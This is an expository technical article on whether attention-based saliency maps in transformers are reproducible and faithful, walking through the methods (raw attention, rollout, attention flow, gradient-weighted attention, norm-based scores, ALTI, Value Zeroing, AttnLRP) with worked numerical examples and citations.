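# Reproducibility of attention-based explanations in transformers across models and layers

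## What attention-based explanations are and what they claim

An attention-based explanation is a map of which parts of an input mattered to a transformer's output, made wholly or partly from the model's attention weights. The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models and many image models. Inside it, each word or image patch repeatedly gathers information from the others, and an attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one gives to another. Colouring each word of a film review by the weight it received produces a saliency map, which gives each word or patch a score meant to show how much it mattered.

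Attention maps take little extra computation because the model already computes the weights. However, they may not be reproducible. A map could change if a researcher runs the same model on another machine, retrains it from a different random start, switches to a larger model, or reads the weights at another layer. Even a reproducible map may misrepresent how the model works.

### Tokens, heads and layers

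A transformer works on a list of tokens. In text, these are words or pieces of words. The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches becomes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The model represents each token as a vector (768 numbers in the smallest of the paper's three models) and adds a code for the token's position.

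Many classifiers add a class token, written [CLS], to the front of the input that doesn't represent any word or patch. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) notes that BERT, a much-studied language model, bases its classifications on this token's final vector. That vector must therefore contain whatever the decision needs from the rest of the input, so people who want to explain a classification usually start from the class token's attention weights.

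Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention described here. From each token's vector the model computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with learned matrices. Queries and keys determine the weights, and the values supply the content that moves:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

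Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one per row, and $d$ is the number of components in each key. The product $QK^{T}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which measures how well the two match. Dot products tend to grow with the number of components (if these are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$), and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ offsets this growth. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the row's total, so every row sums to 1. Row $i$ of the resulting attention matrix contains token $i$'s weights on all tokens, including itself. Multiplying by $V$ produces the weighted average of the values for each token. In models that generate text, a mask also sets the weights on later tokens to zero.

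Each such computation is called a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The base version of BERT has 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12. The models of Dosovitskiy and colleagues range from 144 heads to 512, with the largest having 32 layers of 16. Layer 1 is the layer nearest the input.

Each layer adds its output to a token's vector rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The heads of layer 8 therefore compute their queries, keys and values from the residual stream as it stands after layer 7.

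### How one row becomes a heat map

Take a review that consists of two words, "dull film", with the class token in front. In one head of layer 1, with keys of length $d = 4$, suppose that the class token's query has dot products of 2, 4 and 1 with the keys of the class token, "dull" and "film". Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ leaves 1, 2 and 0.5. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76, and the three weights are 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14. With invented numbers for the other two tokens, the whole attention matrix might look like this:

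| Token that gathers | Share to class token | Share to "dull" | Share to "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| class token | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| "dull" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| "film" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The heat map uses only the first row of weights and does not use the value vectors. Dropping the class token's weight on itself and rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1 gives 0.82 for "dull" and 0.18 for "film". The plotting code then shades "dull" dark and "film" pale.

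Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, describe the same procedure for images. They take the class token's row of 197 weights, drop the first, and arrange the remaining 196 in a 14 × 14 grid overlaid on the image. They use the last layer, layer 12, unless they state otherwise, and combine the heads by keeping the largest weight at each location. The last layer is the usual default. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) describes using this layer as the most direct way to score tokens, but averages over the heads.

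Taking the maximum across heads instead of the average can change which token ranks first. Suppose a second head in the example gives 0.35 to the class token, 0.05 to "dull" and 0.60 to "film". "Dull" still ranks first by the maximum (0.63 against 0.60), but "film" ranks first by the average (0.37 against 0.34). The map also uses very little of what the model computed. A base-size ViT with 197 tokens and 144 heads produces about 5.6 million attention weights per image, and a last-layer map uses 2,352 of them.

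### How attention came to count as explanation

Researchers were reading attention weights as explanations before the transformer existed. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added attention to a recurrent translation network, which processes a sentence word by word, so that it could draw on different source words for each word it produced. They plotted the weights in a grid of English words against French words to see which source positions "were considered more important" for each French word. Three years later, Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability as a possible "side benefit" of their design and showed examples of heads that seemed to follow syntax and pronouns, all from layer 5 of 6. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, applied the same approach to BERT, arguing that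 an attention weight has a clear meaning. For images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues mapped ViT's attention using rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, and concluded that the model attends to regions "semantically relevant for classification". Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, write that attention maps were once a standard way to explain transformers and have since been heavily criticized, but are still widely used for debugging and analysis.

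### Three claims behind one map

Someone who publishes an attention map may be claiming that it shows where a head moved information, ranks the inputs by their effect on the output, or finds the object or phrase a person would point to. One of these claims can be true of a map while another is false.

For a single head, the claim about movement is close to true by construction. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's fundamental action as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. They add that which tokens a head moves information from is completely separable from what it reads there and how it writes it at the destination. The attention matrix describes only the first of these, so a head can give a token a weight of 0.63 and move almost nothing from it if the token's value vector is close to zero.

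The claim about effects is much stronger. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) state the assumption behind it, that inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the output. In their example, a negative film review, high attention on the word "waste" does not establish that the word produced the negative verdict, because the verdict also depends on the values and, in a transformer, on the feed-forward networks and all the later layers. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), who build explanations from attention in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, acknowledge that the weights do not directly determine the output.

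Clark and colleagues found that BERT directs much of its attention to the separator token, which marks the end of each stretch of text, even where this attention seemed to have little effect on the model's output. The token occurs twice in a typical segment of 128 tokens, so an even spread of attention would give it about 1/64. In layers 6 to 10 it gets more than half. Yet from layer 5 on, the gradients for these weights, which measure how much a small change in a weight would change the model's loss, become very small. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to the separator when their usual function does not apply. A map of such a head would correctly show where most of its attention goes, but would be badly misleading if read as a ranking of causes. Researchers dispute how often this happens. Jain and Wallace found that attention mostly fails to explain predictions, while Serrano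 and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that it is a noisy predictor of importance.

Attention weights are also not specific to any one answer a model could give. For a given image, they are the same whether one asks why the model scored "cat" highly or why it scored "dog" low. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) therefore adds gradients of the class score.

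The best-known evidence that attention maps can locate objects comes from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. They trained a ViT without labels, using a method they named DINO, and the class token's attention in the last layer traced the outlines of objects. In *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), masks made from the attention maps overlapped the true objects with a Jaccard score (shared area divided by combined area) of 45.9 per cent for DINO and 27.3 per cent for a ViT trained with labels. These outlines are weak evidence about effects on an output, because DINO's class token had no label to predict during training, so there was no classification for the map to explain, and the ViT trained with labels had worse outlines. According to *Teaching Matters* (2022), the match between attention and objects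 depends on the layer as well as the training method.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. The claim that a map ranks inputs by their effect is a claim about faithfulness. Plausibility concerns whether the map agrees with what a person would point to, and researchers often measure it by comparing the map with passages that people have marked, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also counts the pointing game, which checks whether the map's peak falls on the labelled object, as a plausibility test. An accurate account of where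 one head moved information is faithful to one step of the computation, but it does not by itself explain the decision.

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that looks sensible but has little to do with how the model works. This may be the worst case, since the judge has every reason to rely on it. They also construct a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking maps accompany the correct answers, even though the maps would not describe how the model works. So neither user performance nor human approval can measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to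 be perfectly faithful, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They want faithfulness judged by degree, and the degree may differ between models, tasks and inputs.

Reproducibility guarantees neither quality. Rerunning the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, but that result may still be wrong, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out. As an extreme example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues on explanation methods whose output stays the same even after the model's weights are randomised. Such output is very stable but explains nothing about the model.

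It is unclear whether an unstable attention map must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different maps for two models with identical predictions. But if two models can reach the same predictions through different reasoning, faithful maps should differ between them when their reasoning does. How much instability counts against attention maps therefore depends partly on whether the assumption holds.

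### Five ways to repeat a map

*AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) summarises the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions of three terms. Repeatability means that the same team uses the same setup, reproducibility that a different team uses the same setup, and replicability that both the team and the setup differ. These terms are of limited help for attention maps, where it is more useful to ask which part of the computation changes.

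| What someone does | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same code | trained weights, method, input | machine, software versions, random numbers |
| Reimplements the method | trained weights, input | code, and any choice the description left open |
| Retrains with another seed | architecture, data, settings | trained weights |
| Uses another model variant | input, method | size, training objective, architecture, fine-tuning or released weights |
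| Reads another layer | model, input | the quantity itself |

Rerunning the code with the same trained weights should change an attention map least, because computing the map normally involves no random draws. The remaining differences come from rounding. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) note that many mathematical operations give slightly different numbers on different hardware and in different implementations. If the method samples anything, fixing the seed may not be enough, because the same seed can produce different internal states in different software libraries (*Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, 2026).

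Reimplementing a method tests its written description as much as its result. Two teams that both report "last-layer attention" may merge heads by the maximum or by the average, and that choice alone can change which word scores highest, as in the two-head example above. Raff tried in 2019 to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded for 63.5 per cent of them, as cited in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024).

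A refit is a model trained again with the same architecture, data and settings but a different random seed. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs but does not directly constrain the attention weights, so two refits can give the same answers with different attention maps. If both start from random values, there is also no reason to expect head 3 in one to correspond to head 3 in the other. Sometimes the answers differ too. Desai and colleagues cite 16 training runs of LeNet5, a small image network older than the transformer, that used identical settings and ended with accuracies between 8.6 and 99.0 per cent. This is an extreme case and a poor guide to how much transformers will vary.

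Researchers can test how general an attention pattern is by looking for it in another variant of the model. Clark and colleagues saw similarly heavy attention to special tokens in the version of BERT that ignores capital letters, and took this as a sign that the pattern was not an accident of one training run. But *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) compared attention maps from several translation models and found that those from a model that attends to only a few words at a time were much sharper.

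All these comparisons require a decision about what counts as the same map. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* follows earlier work in distinguishing between reproducing an outcome, an analysis and an interpretation. Two maps can differ in most of their values and still support the same interpretation, such as "the model relies on the bird's head". Agreement on an interpretation is a weaker result than recovering the same ranking of patches.

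### Why another layer is a different quantity

Rerunning, reimplementing, retraining or swapping the model is meant to compute the same quantity again under changed conditions. Reading attention weights from another layer computes a different quantity, because each layer has its own query and key matrices and, in Vaswani and colleagues' design, applies them to the previous layer's output. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) cautions in a footnote that the input to an attention module is not necessarily the input to the model. Only the first layer's weights apply to vectors that each still represent a single word or patch.

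In layer 1 of the "dull film" matrix, "film" gives 0.70 of its attention to "dull". The vector at the position of "film" then still includes the original word, plus a mixture that comes largely from "dull". Suppose that in layer 2 the class token gives 0.80 of its attention to this position. A heat map of layer 2 then highlights "film", while a heat map of layer 1 highlights "dull". Each map correctly describes its own head, but the class token may well have received the same information, the reviewer's "dull", by both routes. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream at a position often reserves part of its space for information about other tokens. A milder form of the problem existed before transformers. In the translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues, the vector for each source word already summarised the words around it.

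A disagreement between layers is not by itself a failed replication. It is a problem only for claims that assume all layers share one attention pattern, such as "the model attends to 'dull'", which names no layer. If the attention maps of layers 1 and 2 put different words first, both can be right about where their heads moved information, but at most one can be right as a ranking of the words by their effect on the output. Using attention to produce that ranking requires justifying the choice of layer or finding a defensible way to combine layers.

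## How attention from many layers becomes one saliency map

A last-layer attention map describes one mixing step among vectors that the earlier layers have already mixed. Most methods that try to account for those earlier layers build a matrix for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every token it could draw on. They then multiply these matrices, from the last layer down to the first, and read off the class token's row. The methods differ mainly in what they put into the matrices, which may be the attention weights alone, the weights multiplied by gradients, or a measurement of the vectors that the heads move.

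### Reading a single layer

Raw attention, the method behind the "dull film" heat map, skips the multiplication and uses the class token's row from one layer. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) advises against averaging the maps of all layers, because averaging blurs the signal and ignores the layers' different roles.

Averaging over heads has a similar weakness. If one head out of twelve drives the decision, it still gets only a twelfth of the weight in the average. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) therefore reject the plain average in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, citing an earlier finding by Voita and colleagues that heads differ in importance.

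Grad-CAM offers a way to weight the heads. It comes from convolutional networks, an older kind of image model whose layers produce a stack of feature maps, each a grid of activations laid out like the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of one class's score with respect to each feature map, averages that gradient over the grid to get a single weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. To move the method onto a transformer, researchers usually let the heads of the last attention layer play the part of the feature maps:

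$$\text{map}=\Big(\sum_h g_h\,A^{h}_{[CLS]}\Big)^{+}$$

Here $A^{h}_{[CLS]}$ is the class token's row in head $h$ (without its weight on itself), $g_h$ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that row, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. Chefer and colleagues point out that applying Grad-CAM to the model's final vectors instead fails because only the class token's final vector reaches the classifier, so the gradient for every image patch is zero.

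Unlike raw attention, Grad-CAM gives different maps for the classes "cat" and "dog". But it still uses only one layer, and it treats each position in that layer as standing for one patch. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) cautions that transformer maps need a different interpretation from convolutional ones, since the evidence also passes through class tokens, residual connections and heads.

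### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced the multiplication step in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They had trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In their examples, the raw weights were almost uniform above layer 3, so a last-layer map barely distinguished the input words. They proposed treating the model as a graph in which attention weights connect each token to every token at the layer below. If each weight is the proportion of information that passes along its connection, then multiplying the weights along a path gives the proportion that travels the whole path. Adding these products over all paths between the class token at the top and an input word gives that word's score, which can be computed by matrix multiplication.

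The graph also needs connections for the residual stream. With the tokens' old vectors as $V$, Abnar and Zuidema write the new ones as $V + AV = (I + A)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of $I + A$ sum to 2, so they halve them:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\,\bar A^{(l)}+\tfrac12\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

$\bar A^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$ averaged over heads, $L$ is the number of layers, and the class token's row of $R$ is the saliency map. (Chefer and colleagues write rollout without the halves. This doubles every score once per layer and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

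The equal split between attention and the residual connection comes from making the rows sum to 1, not from a measurement. The derivation also leaves out the feed-forward networks, and it omits the value matrix, as if each head copied the tokens' vectors unchanged.

A two-layer model with three tokens, [CLS], a and b, illustrates the multiplication. Each triple in the table lists the shares given to these tokens, in that order.

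| Row | Attention weights | With half the weight on the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Layer 1, a | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 0.55, 0.45 |
| Layer 1, b | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 0.05, 0.95 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.4, 0.05 |

Raw attention from layer 2 puts a far ahead of b, by 0.8 to 0.1. Rollout multiplies the layer 2 row by the layer 1 matrix:

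- [CLS]: 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.33
- a: 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.2775
- b: 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.3925

Now b scores higher than a. The class token still attends heavily to position a in layer 2, but by then 45 per cent of the content at that position came from b, and the class token had also taken in b directly in layer 1. Multiplying the attention weights without the residual term gives 0.02, 0.11 and 0.87, which makes b look like almost the only input that mattered.

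The choice of one half therefore strongly affects the result. If attention accounts for 20 per cent of each new vector and the residual for 80, the same calculation gives 0.689 for [CLS], 0.164 for a and 0.147 for b, so a again ranks above b. In this example, the two words swap ranks when attention's share is about 28 per cent, even though the attention weights stay the same.

Measurements on real models suggest that rollout's equal split gives too much weight to other tokens. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) compared the length of the vector each token receives from other tokens with the length of the vector it keeps of its own. In BERT-base, the part from other tokens averaged 18.8 per cent of the two lengths combined, whereas the equal split implies 48.6 per cent. The measured values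 ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent, so no single constant would suit every token and layer. The average was 37 per cent in BERT-tiny, which has few layers, and 15 per cent in BERT-large, so rollout's error is larger in the deeper model.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, replaced the fixed residual share of one half with measured shares but kept attention weights for the rest of the matrix. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between rollout and a gradient-based saliency map rose from −0.24 to 0.19. The correlation is still weak, which suggests that the residual share is only part of the problem.

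### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method uses the same graph but treats each weight as a capacity, the most that can flow through that connection. For each input token, a maximum-flow algorithm finds how much can flow from the class token at the top down to that input. A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

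In the example, the routes to a can carry 0.1 through [CLS], 0.4 through position a and 0.05 through position b, a total of 0.55. The routes to b can carry 0.3, 0.4 and 0.05 through the same three positions, a total of 0.75. The input [CLS] gets 0.55, all through its own position. Attention flow and rollout both rank b first, but attention flow ties a with [CLS], while rollout ranks [CLS] above a. The three attention flow scores add up to 1.85 because the algorithm scores each input separately and can reuse the same capacity for each.

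Abnar and Zuidema observe that flow tends to spread its scores over a set of important tokens, while rollout gives sharper maps. They give the time complexity of rollout as on the order of $Ln^2$ for $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, and that of flow as $L^2n^4$. For a 12-layer vision transformer with 197 tokens, these expressions equal roughly 470,000 and 220 billion. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments because it was too slow.

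Eggen and colleagues cite a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) that attention-flow scores are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players of a game, and that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values. However, the payoff here is an amount of attention, so a fair division of it is not necessarily a fair division of credit for the class score.

Like raw attention, both methods give the same map for every class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses rollout for a vision transformer, arguing that it stays close to how the model routes information from patches to the class token. This argument better supports using rollout to describe routing than to rank inputs by their effect on the output.

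### Weighting attention by gradients and relevance

Moving information from a token can lower a class's score as well as raise it. Rollout counts both as importance. Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method therefore takes in a chosen class as well as the attention matrices, and it works as follows:

1. Start with a relevance of 1 at the output for the chosen class and pass it backwards through the network, splitting it at each operation among the inputs to that operation. This technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), assigns a relevance to every attention weight in every layer.
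2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply relevance and gradient for each weight, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix.
4. Multiply the resulting matrices across layers and read the class token's row.

With layers counted from the input, the formula is

$$\bar A^{(l)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(l)}\odot R^{(l)})^{+}\big],\qquad C=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}$$

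where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads, and $R^{(l)}$ now stands for the relevance of layer $l$'s attention weights. The paper itself counts blocks from the output, so its "block 1" is the last layer. Anyone who reimplements the method and misses this will read the wrong end of the model.

In a transformer, the backward pass in step 1 can distort relevance scores at two kinds of operation. The first is a residual connection, which adds two vectors. If two corresponding entries are 101 and −100, their sum is 1, and splitting a relevance of 1 in proportion gives them scores of 101 and −100. The total is still correct, but the individual scores become very large. The second is a matrix product, where the standard rule assigns the full relevance to each factor, so the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues rescale the scores at both kinds of operation to keep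 the total fixed.

Their 2021 method drops the relevance pass and uses the attention weights themselves:

$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\big],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and the update runs once per layer from the first to the last. In the "dull film" review, the class token gives "dull" a weight of 0.63 in one head and 0.05 in the other, and gives "film" 0.14 and 0.60, so a plain average ranks "film" first. Suppose the gradients of the "negative" score are 0.5 and 0.2 for the weights on "dull", and 0.1 and −0.4 for those on "film". Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.315 and 0.01 for "dull", which average 0.16. For "film" the products are 0.014 and −0.24, and setting the negative one to zero gives an average of 0.007, so "dull" now ranks first. The map doesn't show that "film" counted against the "negative" verdict,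 because setting negative products to zero makes a token that lowers the class score look the same as one that has no effect.

The method also extends to models that process text and images in separate streams. Chefer and colleagues keep one matrix for each pairing of streams. The matrices that link text to image start at zero, because neither stream contains information about the other until a layer connects them.

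The 2021 method adds the identity to account for the residual, as rollout does, but the balance between the identity and $\bar A$ depends on the size of the gradients. If the entries of $\bar A$ are around 0.01, a path that mixes tokens in two layers contributes only about 0.0001, and the product is close to the identity plus the sum of the layers' matrices. The method then behaves much like an average over layers. Grad-SAM, which Eggen and colleagues build on, explicitly averages the same gradient-weighted attention over all layers and heads. In a model with much larger gradients, the same 2021 formula would give far more weight to multi-layer paths.

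### Measuring the vectors that move

Gradients say how the output would respond to a small change in a weight. A more direct question is how much a head actually moved. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite a head's output for token $i$ as a sum with one term for each token it draws on:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. Each token's score is the norm of its weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$.

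Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, and their transformed vectors have norms of 0.1 and 2. The contributions are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the second token contributes five times as much as the first, but an attention map would wrongly rank it lower.

In BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the norms within a head typically vary by about 22 per cent around their average, although in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The correction matters most for special tokens. For the separator token, attention weight and norm had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that give it large weights tend to draw little from it. For most other tokens the correlation was only −0.06. This fits Clark and colleagues' suspicion that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply.

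Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) extend the sum to the residual connection and to layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard spread. The residual connection is already a sum, and normalization can be written as one if the analysis treats the actual vector's spread as a fixed divisor. This splits the attention block's output exactly into one vector $T_i(x_j)$ per token, and the 18.8 per cent figure for BERT-base comes from this breakdown. These norm-based scores describe one layer at a time. To get a map for the whole model, Modarressi and colleagues add the normalization step after the feed-forward network and multiply the resulting matrices as in rollout. They don't add an identity matrix because the scores already include the residual.

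Length alone can mislead when vectors point in opposite directions. If two tokens contribute 3 and −1 along the same axis, the output is 2, and a norm-based score credits the tokens with 75 and 25 per cent. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, propose ALTI, which instead asks how close each contribution lies to the output $y_i$ of the attention block:

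$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values, which makes it less sensitive than ordinary length to the few very large components that transformer vectors often have. In the example, the contribution of 3 is at distance 1 from the output, so its unscaled score is 2 − 1 = 1. The contribution of −1 is at distance 3 and would score 2 − 3 = −1, which the formula sets to zero. ALTI therefore gives the first token a share of 1 and the other token a share of 0. Setting negative scores to zero keeps every row a set of shares that sum to 1, but the shares no longer show that the other token reduced the output. ALTI then multiplies the layers' matrices, as rollout does.

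Neither GlobEnc nor ALTI splits the feed-forward network's output among the tokens. Modarressi and colleagues explain that this is because the network applies a non-linear function, so its output for a sum of contributions isn't the sum of its outputs for each one.

Value Zeroing, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces, gets around this by experiment. To find how much token $i$ depends on token $j$ in a layer, it replaces $j$'s value vector with zeros in every head, runs the rest of the layer (including the feed-forward network) and measures how far $i$'s output vector has turned:

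$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j},\ \tilde x_i\big)$$

The method leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the original and modified outputs use the same attention weights. Deleting the token would change those weights too. Scoring every token requires partially rerunning each layer once per token, which for a 197-token image is comparable to running the model 197 times. Because the method removes one token at a time, if two tokens supply the same information, zeroing either may change little and both may look unimportant.

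Its scores also describe single layers, and the paper uses rollout to combine them into a map for the whole model. All the methods that multiply layers assume that whatever a later layer takes from a position is mixed in the same proportions as the position itself, and better matrices cannot remove this assumption. In the worked example, position a holds 55 per cent a and 45 per cent b after layer 1, so rollout splits whatever layer 2 takes from that position 55 to 45. But a head's value matrix selects which part of a vector it reads. If a head in layer 2 picked up only the part that came from a, the true share of b on that route would be zero.

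### Passing the output score backwards

Relevance propagation can avoid this assumption if it runs all the way to the input, because it then follows the components that each operation used. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) designed AttnLRP for transformers. It starts from the score of one output, such as a class or the next word, and passes that score back through every operation in every layer, including the feed-forward networks, until each input token has a signed score. It also gives scores for the neurons inside the model. It is meant to satisfy conservation, which means that the scores at each layer should add up to the output being explained.

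Each type of operation needs its own rule:

- For a linear step, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and that output has a relevance of 2, they receive 3 and −1. A tiny constant in the denominator, ε, prevents division by zero.
- For the product of attention weights and values, each factor receives half. This avoids the doubling described above.
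- For the softmax, the score $z_{ij}$ behind an attention weight receives $z_{ij}\,(R_{ij}-\alpha_{ij}\sum_k R_{ik})$, where $R_{ij}$ is the relevance of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The subtraction reflects the fact that one weight can only rise if others fall.
- For layer normalization and for the non-linear function in the feed-forward network, relevance passes through unchanged.

Achtibat and colleagues show that the normalization rule, which passes relevance straight through, follows from making a linear approximation at zero. An approximation at the vector itself would assign it almost no relevance, because doubling a vector before normalizing it leaves the result almost the same. They cite a calculation that around 99 per cent of the relevance would then disappear into a constant term.

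Of the methods above, only AttnLRP keeps negative evidence in the final map. In the 3 and −1 example, the norm-based score gives the second token a quarter of the credit, ALTI gives it none, and AttnLRP shows that the token lowered the output. But AttnLRP requires more choices. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues replace the ε rule with the γ rule, which favours positive contributions and reduces noise. "AttnLRP" therefore refers to different calculations in text and image models.

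An older variant, CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022), holds the attention weights constant and sends all the relevance through the values. Early implementations of CP-LRP also skipped the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues argue that the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP should depend on the layer's depth. In BERT, holding the weights constant in the middle and late layers brought the scores closer to the effect of deleting each word, while AttnLRP's half-and-half rule could work better in early layers.

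They also prove that the half-and-half rule can give two maps for one function. For example, $2\times3\times4=24$ can be computed in two orders. If the code computes $2\times3$ first, the rule gives 12 to the product and 12 to the 4, then splits the product's 12 equally, so the scores for 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 6 and 12. If the code computes $3\times4$ first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero would remove all 24 in either order. This matters for linear attention, a variant without the softmax, because switching between $(QK^{\top})V$ and $Q(K^{\top}V)$ leaves the predictions unchanged but could change the explanation. You and colleagues found that the two orders did produce different attributions in small networks of this kind.

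### What a change of depth or architecture can break

Rollout has a further problem in deep models because multiplying the layers' matrices makes rows more alike. Each row of the product is a weighted average of the rows of the matrix below it, and repeated averaging reduces the differences between rows. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when some pair of rows has no overlap. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the layers' coefficients.

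Layer 1 of the worked example has a coefficient of 0.65 with the residual and 0.3 without it. If twelve layers each had a coefficient of 0.65, the rollout matrix would have a coefficient of at most $0.65^{12}$, or about 0.006. The class token's map would then be almost the same as any other token's. It would mainly show which inputs get the most attention overall, and very little about which inputs contributed to the class token in particular. Biccari and colleagues found that rows grew more alike with depth in transformers trained to predict age from blood chemistry. They stress that this alone is not evidence of learning, since it can result from the way rollout composes the layers.

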